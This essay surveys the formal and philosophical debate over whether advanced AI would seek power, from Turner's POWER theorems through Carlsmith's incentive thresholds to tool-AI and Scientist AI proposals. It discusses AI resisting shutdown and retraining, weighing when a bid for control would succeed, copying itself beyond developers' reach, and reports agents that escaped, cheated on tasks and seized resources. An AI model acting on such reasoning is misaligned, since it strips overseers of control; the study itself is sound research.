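The argument uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. The agent is always in some *state*, such as a square on a board. An *action* moves it to another state or keeps it where it is. Each state has a *reward*, a number the agent collects whenever it is there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an *optimal policy* collects at least as much reward as any other. The *discount rate*, γ (gamma), sets how much weight later rewards get. A reward *n* steps away is multiplied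 by γⁿ, so one point per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

In this model a goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and power is the ability to do well at many different goals. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot control that reward. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. The fraction in front converts the total, which would grow without limit as γ approached 1, into an average per step.

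In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to an end state, A, where the agent stays for ever. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can go on to B, C or D and stay there for ever. A computer gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

In A the agent has no choices left, so the POWER of A is the average of a single draw, or 1/2. At the junction it can pick the best of three end states. The largest of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the POWER of the junction is 3/4.

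If the agent is very patient, the reward at the junction hardly matters, because the agent passes through it only once. The best choice depends on which of the four end states has the highest reward. Their rewards come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest, and going right is therefore best three times in four. This result holds for any distribution that doesn't produce ties, whereas the figures for POWER depend on all values being equally likely.

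Turner and colleagues mostly avoid assuming a particular distribution. They take a list of rewards, assign it to the states in every possible order, and count how often each choice is optimal. Suppose the rewards for the four end states are 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them, and A gets the 10 in only 6, so going right is best in the other 18. The general result guarantees less than this three-to-one margin. If the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other, and the connections between states meet some further conditions, then going to the larger side is optimal for at least as many of the orderings as going to the smaller side. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper.

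Shutdown corresponds to A, since an agent that has been switched off stays off and has no further choices. If there were 999 other end states instead of three, being off would be best for only one goal in a thousand. Turner and colleagues give the example of a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means that a ghost kills the player and the game ends, while the other directions keep thousands of possible futures open. If the rules stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the usual score, a patient optimal player still tends not to go left.

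This is a reply to the claim that only an evolved creature would have a reason to stay alive. The agent in the model did not evolve and does not fear death. It avoids the off state because few goals are best achieved by being off.

### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their model has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in and finds the best policy without error, which is rarely the case in real tasks. In an appendix, they point out that some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, although it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery.

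The result about shutdown also requires the agent to give weight to later rewards. At the fork, an agent that considered only the next reward would compare the reward for A with the reward for the junction, and would go right only half the time.

Even for patient agents, having more options is not always better. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one position gives access to three end states and has a POWER of 3/4, while another gives access to only two of the three and has a POWER of 2/3. For two thirds of the possible goals, the best policy goes straight to the position with less POWER, because going through the other would be a detour. Similarly, a traveller whose train stops at the local suburban station has no reason to go into the city centre to catch it, even though the central station has trains to more places.

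For the question of competition, the model's most important omission is other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they don't yet understand formally if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. Their proofs are about keeping options open, and the step from there to competing with people depends on the informal premise about scarcity.

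The assumption of perfect choice was the easiest to relax. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced it with the much weaker condition that changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices. They call such agents *retargetable* and found that many different ways of making decisions qualify. If an agent can reach one place by going left and three by going right, there are more ways to redirect it to the right, whether or not it chooses perfectly.

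### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad doubts that the thesis can support fears of catastrophe. He separates three claims that are easily confused: that power would help agents with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The pessimists' argument depends on the third claim. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

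Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to Russell's robot, and that there is a 5 percent chance of somebody switching it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises the expected value of the trip from 0.95 to 1. If the robot cares only about coffee, it will disable the switch, and would do so for a far smaller gain. If it also has an aversion to defying people that outweighs a gain of 0.05, it will leave the switch alone. So the last line of Russell's inference follows only for a robot with no other concerns, which is how Russell described it. But the aversion needed to stop the robot grows with the value of its goal. A robot whose goal was worth a million cups of coffee would gain 50,000 by disabling the switch, and a slight reluctance to defy people would no longer stop it. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise open-ended goals, which no amount of resources would satisfy.

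Thorstad also objects that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which is different from trying to disempower people. An agent might want to stay on in order to save the whales, for example. This objection is right about catastrophe, but competition requires less. If people want to be able to switch a machine off and the machine prevents them, it has taken some control from them, whatever its goal.

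A more technical objection is to the way the argument counts states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and which it can never leave. In the example of the fork, A would become a region with nine end states, one for each of nine sheep. Nine of the twelve end states would then be on the left, so the best policy would go left three times in four. If real agents behaved like this, engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If they didn't, because any sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

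This is a good objection to the counting, but the case for survival does not depend on counting. Tarsney compares the *lotteries* open to an agent, meaning the sets of probabilities it can give to the various outcomes. An agent that is off can do nothing, so it has only one lottery. An agent that is on could usually get the same lottery by sitting still, and it has others to choose from. Staying on is then at least as good for every goal and better for many, however finely one divides up the outcomes. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised, because it assumes that staying on has no drawbacks and that a machine sitting still has the same effects as one that is off. The argument would also fail for an agent whose goal included being off when people wanted it off, because sitting still would not be a substitute.

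The comparison also becomes harder when neither option contains the other, as in most real choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would tend to choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have one of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three of the outcomes perfect and one worthless does better with the first power, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees a good result, while boosting a good outcome gives a good result only five times in six. An agent that finds only one outcome any good does better with the second, because it gets that outcome half the time by boosting it and only a third of the time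 by ruling out another. So we cannot say which power is greater without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly any outcome is close to ideal for nearly any goal. This doesn't settle whether trying to gain such power would be worth the risk.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a narrower result in *Instrumental Divergence*. If an agent's desires were chosen at random, he finds, rationality would bias it only towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more options open. Thorstad, following Gallow, adds that getting rid of humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with. But an AI could keep people around and still control them, as humans do with gorillas.

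### Goals that nobody picks at random

Thorstad's most important objection is that no one chooses an AI's goals by shuffling a list. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't show how likely he is to commit one. Similarly, an AI whose goals favour accepting shutdown need not have come close to having different goals.

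In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier working paper, Thorstad calls this fault *designer neutrality*, because the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs its own argument, since a theorem about shuffled rewards doesn't establish it. This seems right, because the theorem describes what to expect when the goals are completely unknown, and people have some knowledge of the goals of the systems they train.

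The working paper also describes a "wise fool" problem, in which an AI is assumed to be clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. As evidence that real systems understand, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Russell had suggested that such a machine might give everybody tumours in order to run more trials. GPT-4o refused to consider that plan and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that a language model can recognise the objection to a monstrous plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it had the means to carry one out, as the con artist example showed.

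In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to bring training into the mathematics. They start with an agent that has already learned to behave well in training, and consider only the goals that fit its behaviour there, which they call the *training-compatible goal set*. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

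Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Training never covered the states reachable from there, so shuffling their rewards doesn't change how the agent behaved in training. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once but can return to some of the other states repeatedly, collecting their rewards each time. If there are *n* such states and the agent is patient enough, it will avoid shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each group of shuffled goals. With three states that is 3/4, as at the fork, and with 99 it is 99 percent.

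This answers one objection to the original argument, that training would have weeded out the bad goals, because every goal in the set would have passed the training. It also explains how an agent could accept every instruction in the laboratory and later resist shutdown without having hidden anything.

Krakovna and Kramar's repair is incomplete because it relies on two further assumptions. It supposes that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, and that the new situation leads to none of the states the agent met in training. Together, these assumptions mean that training has no influence on what the agent chooses in the new situation, where its goals are as arbitrary as they were for Turner and colleagues. By the same reasoning, a child who had learned not to steal in one town would be as likely as not to steal in the next. Real learners carry some of what they have learned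 into new situations, although the CoinRun agent shows that they may carry over the wrong part. No theorem of this kind can settle what today's training methods instil, which is an empirical question.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. This matters because negative rewards can make shutting down the better choice. If an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 lost a point at every step in the new situation, it would lose 10 points, after discounting, by carrying on for ever, and none by shutting down if that carried no penalty.

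They list these assumptions themselves and ask for research on how often the assumptions hold. That probably varies from case to case. Their model fits poorly when an AI has practised accepting shutdown in thousands of varied situations. It fits better when an AI gets its first real opportunity to copy itself to a computer its developers don't control, if nothing in its training resembled that.

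## Whether an AI would act on the usefulness of power

An AI might not seek power even if power would help it reach almost any goal. Alex Turner, who led the work on the theorem about keeping options open, argues on his website, TurnTrout, that the world limits which plans can succeed, but which of those plans an agent picks depends on its psychology.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith sets out what else has to be true before an AI "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He groups these conditions under agency, motivation and incentives. He thinks the usual argument and some of his own earlier work are too vague about incentives. The usual argument shows that an AI would have some reason to seek power, but not that this reason would outweigh the AI's reasons not to.

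### Agency

To seek power because it is useful, an AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, and its plans must guide what it does. A language model that writes a heist novel has in some sense planned a robbery, but the plan guides only the story. The AI must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and a bid for power must be among the plans it considers. It might never consider one, just as an honest bookkeeper may go through a whole career without working out how to embezzle.

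Carlsmith expects developers to meet most of these conditions on purpose, because an AI has to plan and follow through to run a company or finish a week-long coding project. He is less sure that an AI would consider a bid for power, since a well-designed AI might not. But he expects an effective planner to search widely for ways to reach its goals, and that search could also turn up rogue options.

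Some people argue that advanced AI would become a consistent planner even if nobody wanted it to, because inconsistency leads to losses. Omohundro's traveller, for example, kept paying to move between three cities. Tarsney is sceptical of these *coherence arguments* and cites criticisms by the philosophers Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley. One gap in the arguments is that the traveller could refuse to pay to return to any city they had already left. They would then lose at most $20, even though their preferences would still be circular.

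Consistency doesn't imply ambition either. Somebody who always prefers to spend the evening asleep in an armchair is consistent. Any behaviour can also be described as maximising something, which suggests that the coherence arguments rule nothing out. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021), a researcher at the group AI Impacts, replies that an observer's ability to tell a consistent story about a creature doesn't make the creature consistent, because consistency also depends on its internal preferences. She thinks the arguments describe a real pressure, which acts when agents reform themselves or when people design and select agents for success. This is plausible, but the strength of the pressure depends on how much harm an inconsistency does. A coding agent with circular preferences about variable names may never lose a customer because of them.

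Present-day models may still lack this kind of consistency. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the pseudonymous writer williawa (2026) argues that today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned, but that this doesn't turn into scheming largely because they are bad at *conceptual reasoning*, the philosophy-like thinking people use where no experiment or proof is available. williawa therefore opposes efforts to improve this ability ahead of others. If this explanation is right, whether AIs become dangerous agents depends partly on which skills developers choose to train first.

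### Motivation

To seek power, an AI must care at least partly about outcomes in the world, and far enough ahead for power to be useful. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. More computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to hack into anything to get it. An AI tasked with growing a company over five years has plenty of time. He sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the unlimited future, but an AI could come to do so by accident. For example, it might learn to be "harmless" and interpret this as minimising harm for the rest of time.

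The usual argument includes the further assumption that an advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal. Amodei regards this as one of the pessimists' most important hidden assumptions. In his account of their argument, developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model learns this as a general lesson and applies it to the real world, which it treats as one more task.

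Amodei answers that models are psychologically much messier than this. In pre-training they pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from what people have written. He says that post-training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than to give the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so that the model needn't work out its methods from the goal alone. Similarly, an employee who has learned to ask before spending company money doesn't have to work out from a sales target whether to ask.

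Amodei runs a company that makes such models, so he has unusually good evidence but also an interest in the answer. He acknowledges that models are becoming more coherent over long periods, because longer tasks require it. Carlsmith's condition can still hold despite Amodei's objection, because it requires only that the AI care at least a little about some outcome. A person who cares about family, football and money can still plan a theft. Having many motives matters because some of them may count against the theft.

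A long-range goal also has to last. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue it. Gallow, however, finds that rationality does favour preserving one's desires. Both can be right about different moments. Someone determined to stop gambling has good reason to ask the casino to bar them, even though they may be acting on what they want at the time if they later give in. An AI that looks ahead could similarly take precautions against its own retraining.

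### Incentives

Even an AI with the agency and motivation needed to seek power will not try if it expects to do worse by trying than by not trying. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal from her company by hacking into its payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she does, she will have about $10 million but will have to live on the run under another name.

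Four things affect her choice. *Satisfaction* is how happy she is to keep doing her job. *Ambition* is how much she wants $10 million on those terms, and *inhibition* is how much she minds the lying and stealing needed to get it. *Failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, especially one that gets the police involved.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gets 0.9 of what it wants by complying with people, 1 if a bid for power succeeds, and 0 if the bid fails. The bid's expected value then equals its probability of success, so the AI should try only if that probability is above 90 percent. At even odds, it would give up 0.9 for an expected 0.5.

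More generally, let complying be worth *c*, success *s* and failure *f*. The bid is worth *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and if success is the best of the three, this exceeds *c* when

*p* > (*c* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

| The AI | Complying (*c*) | Success (*s*) | Failure (*f*) | Tries if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| More content with complying | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
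| Less content with complying | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Dislikes what it would have to do | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 95% |
| Dreads failure | 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 99% |
| Wants far more than people will give it | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9% |

Designers can try to change any of these values. If the AI's dislike of the necessary steps reduces the value of success by 0.1, or if complying already gives the AI everything it wants, success is worth no more than complying. Such an AI would not seek power even if it were certain to succeed, and the weak design claim is that people could build this kind of system. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the kind of AI in the bottom row, whose goal is so open-ended that it would accept a nine in ten chance of failure.

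Greater capability mainly changes *p*. If its developers make the AI in the starting case more powerful without changing what it wants, it still complies when its chance of success is 1 percent or 50 percent, but at 95 percent it makes a bid for power. It had no hidden plan while it was weaker, and its good behaviour was sincere in the sense that complying was its best option. So a long record of good behaviour from systems that had no chance of winning is only weak evidence of how a system that has a chance will behave.

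An AI has to turn down catastrophic bids for power that would succeed, but nobody can safely test this by giving it a real opportunity. Developers can study how it behaves when no such bid could succeed, and must then work out whether that behaviour will carry over. Carlsmith calls this fundamental difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025).

Carlsmith doesn't think this requires an AI to share human values. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to care about strange things, and in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith grants that its motives might be alien but argues that it could still be safe if it followed instructions in the situations that matter. In the table's terms, an AI could have very odd reasons for valuing compliance, as long as it preferred complying to making a bid for power whenever the bid could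 succeed. This is less demanding than giving a machine the whole of human morality, but it includes exactly the situations that developers can't test in advance.

### When winning is easy

Much of the older literature assumed a very large *p*. It imagined a superintelligent AI with what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for it to dominate the world completely. Carlsmith points out that the argument is much simpler if the AI can win easily and by many different methods. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure. Its inhibitions also matter less, since an AI that objects to violence, for example, may find a way to gain power through persuasion alone. The remaining question is whether ruling the world would be worth even slightly more to the AI than complying. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the chance of success is 99.9 percent, trying has an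 expected value of 0.999, so an AI that gets 0.99 by complying would still try.

Without such an advantage, the details of the AI's options and motives matter again. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" but not obvious that the first superintelligent AI would have the advantage if abilities rose very fast, since it would appear in a world with many others only slightly weaker, some guarding it and some belonging to rival companies. But the guards might join the AI or act independently. He therefore thinks the default path leads to people staying in charge only because they have successfully restricted what AIs can do, or because AIs choose not to seek power.

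He calls these two kinds of protection *option control* and *motivation control*, and notes that societies use both against crime, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Better security lowers an AI's chance of success, while training can raise the value it places on complying. Offering the AI a share of the gains in return for cooperation would also make compliance more attractive, if each side could trust the other to keep the deal.

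Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the usefulness of power implies little about whether seeking it would be an AI's best option. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more is always better for him, whatever he already has and whatever he must do to get it. Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks that predictions of catastrophe need the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power would be the AI's best option all things considered, even if that meant destroying humanity.

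It is fair to demand that of someone who predicts extinction, but an AI that secretly kept some computing power from its owners would already be competing with them, perhaps at little risk.

### Predictions without knowing the goal

Working out the threshold requires some idea of what the AI values. Gallow and Tarsney each investigate how much one can predict without it.

Gallow finds a few biases in agents with random desires, but he doesn't count a general pursuit of power among them. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he warns that some definitions of "power" guarantee that it is useful. Everybody has a use for power if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. But the power in dispute does require giving something up, as when the employee would have to leave her old life behind.

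Tarsney tries to define power without mentioning the agent's goals, as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are. He assumes we know nothing about those goals except that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He proves a different result for each of several definitions.

Under the simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries (sets of possible outcomes with fixed probabilities) and at least one more. An agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, if it picks at random between equally good options. This result applies to free information as well as survival, since an agent can usually ignore information it doesn't need.

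A more demanding definition requires the position to expand what the agent can achieve in every direction, as extra money or energy might do if it made every project more likely to succeed. An agent with unknown goals will then choose the more powerful position with probability 1, and will accept some risk to reach it. If its present position is worth 0.7 to it, the more powerful one 0.8, and a failed attempt 0, it will accept any risk of failure below 12.5 percent, because 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. This is Tarsney's answer to the charge of triviality, and it is a good one, since a willingness to take risks for power is what worries people. But he concedes that real options rarely meet this definition, because most choices make some goals easier to achieve and others harder.

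A looser definition of power covers more cases because it considers only how wide an agent's range of options is, not which outcomes the agent can influence. Under this definition, power may not predict what the agent will do. In Tarsney's counterexample, there are three outcomes, X, Y and Z. If the agent goes up, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the same lottery with X and Y swapped, and an additional lottery of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down therefore gives it more power. But the agent will go up if it prefers X to Y, and down if it prefers Y to X. If its goal is unknown, both preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't help predict the choice.

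Such difficulties, including the lack of a complete ranking by power, shrink as power becomes nearly absolute. Suppose an agent's worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. If it can bring about any outcome it chooses with 99 percent probability, its position is worth at least 0.99, whatever its goal. An agent that would get less than 0.99 by complying would prefer that position, and we can predict this without knowing its goal. More modest powers are much more useful for some goals than for others.

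The agent must also have a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power. If success is worth nearly 1 to it and failure 0, an even chance of success makes the attempt worth about 0.5, so an agent that gets 0.6 by complying won't try. This is why Tarsney says that the thesis predicts more for agents with "a good shot" at such power. It therefore predicts most about systems far more capable than today's. Even then, if an AI's goal includes people remaining in charge, ruling the world isn't its best outcome, and developers who are trying to instil that goal aren't choosing goals at random.

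### Bids for power that make no sense

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), a pseudonymous writer who claims no expertise, argues that people should give up the idea of instrumental convergence. Arepo says it is one of many sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, and that such predictions have seldom come true. Arepo also argues that its definition has been so unclear that it may never have predicted anything, and that on the best interpretation it is a poor guide to how AI behaves. Arepo would replace it with something more grounded, and suspects that scenarios based on it have encouraged warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

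The word "incoherent" is too strong, because Tarsney's definitions are precise and his theorems follow from them. But the most predictive versions of the thesis apply to few real choices, so Arepo's complaint that people rely on it too heavily is reasonable.

Arepo discusses, among other cases, the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give an account of the same wave of incidents that closely fits the thesis, in which swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

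We can't tell why an agent took resources just from seeing that it did. It might take extra computers because it had calculated that they would help, or because training had left it with a habit of taking them. If success becomes unlikely enough, an agent that calculates should stop trying, but one acting from habit may carry on.

In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argued in November that training can give models a tendency to seek power even when power serves no further goal. Amodei had already raised the similar possibility that a model might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. He also lists routes to destructive behaviour that have little to do with power, such as a model concluding that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate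 every other player. But he denies that one can show from first principles that misalignment is even probable.

Taylor combines this tendency with the unevenness of models' abilities. They can be excellent at self-contained tasks that a computer can check, such as hacking, and bad at judging whether a step serves a larger plan. Suppose a plan to seize power has ten steps. A model has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at the first, breaking into an electricity company's network, and a 50 percent chance at each of the other nine. The plan's chance of success is 0.95 × 0.5^9, or about 0.2 percent. No AI in the table would attempt it. A misguided model might, and it would have a 95 percent chance of breaking into the network even though the rest of the plan would almost certainly fail.

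Arepo and Taylor disagree less than their titles suggest, since both doubt that rational calculation alone determines whether an AI would seek power. Arepo takes this as a reason to worry less about AI takeover. Taylor infers that the danger starts earlier, because a model could do serious damage in attempting a takeover before it was capable of succeeding. Taylor's argument is logically stronger, because showing that an AI has no good reason to seek power makes people safe only if the AI acts on good reasons. But his argument doesn't establish how common tendencies to seek power without good reason are. If they do occur, they count against the strong design claim, since nobody would have built the model to compete. They give little support to the inevitability claim, because a model trained differently might not have them.

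Such behaviour could matter even if it were rare. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026; "x-risk" means existential risk), Rohan Subramani estimates about a 90 percent chance that today's AIs try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests. If they do, he sees about an 80 percent chance that this will last until early superintelligence. He still believes that misbehaviour on the few remaining requests would leave more than a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying in the same discussion, thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, although rare lapses make that outcome considerably more likely.

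Even rare bids for power matter because people use AI on such a large scale. If a model made a senseless bid for power once in every hundred million requests and handled a billion requests a day, it would make ten a day. Making the model more content with complying wouldn't help much if it never weighed complying against the alternative. Taylor therefore wants more emphasis on option control, which can block a break-in whatever the model's reason for attempting it.

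## Whether AI can be kept a tool

An AI that takes no actions can't break into an electricity company's network, whatever its motives. So the most direct way to apply the design claim is to build systems that answer questions and let people do the acting. The main proposals for doing this define a tool much more strictly than Altman's remark does.

### Karnofsky's map program

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as his model of a safe AI. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was criticising the research institute where Yudkowsky worked. Google Maps scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't designed to make drivers follow its routes, so nothing in its design would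 lead it to trick them.

Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions that begin the same way, by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains the calculation to the user, including what else the action would cause and which other actions scored well. On this account, a tool can plan as well as an agent. If Hinton's carbon dioxide machine were run as a tool, it might rank "get rid of people" as the best action, but the user would reject it.

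Explaining a plan to people is hard because a plan for a new drug, for example, might rest on millions of calculations, and a readable summary has to leave out nearly all of them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that the summary may omit the drawback people would care about. This could happen without deceit if the program had a poor idea of what matters to people.

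Karnofsky also assumed that programmers could separate calculation from action, although he wasn't highly confident that intelligence always divides this way. Most software in 2012 did, but nobody writes either step in a large neural network. A language model produces text, and a person can take a line of it as advice or a computer can run the same line as an action.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) objects to the assumption that very advanced AI would be one all-purpose agent, though he doesn't try to ban agents. He expects a large collection of services instead, each performing a limited task, and one of those tasks would be developing new services. Together they could do everything that people imagine a superintelligence doing.

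His main example is translation. A superb translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, and might know more about the world than any person. But its job ends once it has turned one text into another. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use all its computation for translating, because extra power or a longer life would not help it translate the text it was given.

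The argument for instrumental convergence assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. Drexler challenges this assumption with the orthogonality thesis, which allows a highly intelligent system to have a goal that expires in two seconds. This seems right, and it explains why Drexler also accepts agents with bounded tasks. It is less clear how many of the things people want from AI are bounded tasks like translation, since some, such as running a company, have no natural end.

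### Bengio's Scientist AI

A more recent proposal is to train AI systems in a way that keeps them from acquiring goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that only estimates probabilities. They write that the degree of agency can help to distinguish between "the dangerous competitor and the useful tool".

They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the range of things a system can do. They think a dangerous agent needs all three, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A self-driving car, for instance, has goals and can act, but its intelligence is narrow. Scientist AI would have broad intelligence, no goals and almost no affordances.

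The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories of cause and effect that might explain the data, and weighs them by how probable they are. An *inference machine* estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true. The system treats what people write as evidence rather than as truth. It takes a sentence in its data to show only that somebody wrote it, and has to infer whether the writer was informed, mistaken or trying to deceive.

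Bengio and colleagues define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, which lets them say when a predictor has a goal. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70 percent, and a developer trains a forecaster with the logarithmic score, which averages 0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*) for a forecast of *q*. The average is highest when *q* is 0.7, so the training rewards only accuracy. If the developer counts rainy days double, the first term becomes 1.4 ln *q*, and the best forecast rises to 1.4/1.7, or about 82 percent. The developer has then put a preference into the training, and the forecaster overestimates the chance of rain as a result.

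When people react to a forecast, more than one forecast can be accurate, which leaves an AI room to choose. A bank might have a 5 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is 5 percent, because its customers stay calm, and a 90 percent chance if the forecast is 90 percent, because they rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the AI's choice between them would greatly affect the bank's chance of surviving. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the AI what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. That question has one right answer, so the AI couldn't use its choice of forecast to pursue a goal.

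Today's chatbots don't meet this standard even when they only talk. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, argues that training assistants to please users teaches them to "care" about the effects of their words and can give them goals that nobody intended. A chatbot without access to a computer may therefore be closer to what Karnofsky called an agent "trapped in a box" than to his map program.

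Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which reported in November 2026 that the first working products were due in 2027. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. The project is well funded but has yet to show that a predictor of this kind can match the best models. Its researchers have published a formal safety case, which LawZero says rests on assumptions and covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The case doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the predictor, and LawZero is currently researching such agents.

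The system will first monitor other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch and the predictor estimates what would follow. If harm is too likely, a safeguard blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues add that the system must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors. They plan to make an early version by adapting an existing advanced model, which would be quicker than training one from scratch but give weaker guarantees, because the existing model has learned to imitate people.

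Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. If the safeguard allows any action with less than a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, will cause about ten harms a day.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

None of these proposals shows that people will be content with tools. Gwern argues that they won't be, because agents will be both more useful and more intelligent.

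The argument about usefulness is mostly about speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The overseer also accounts for a larger share of the delay as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes 10.5 minutes, which is less than six times faster than before. Without the check, it takes half a minute, which is 120 times faster than the original hour.

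People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

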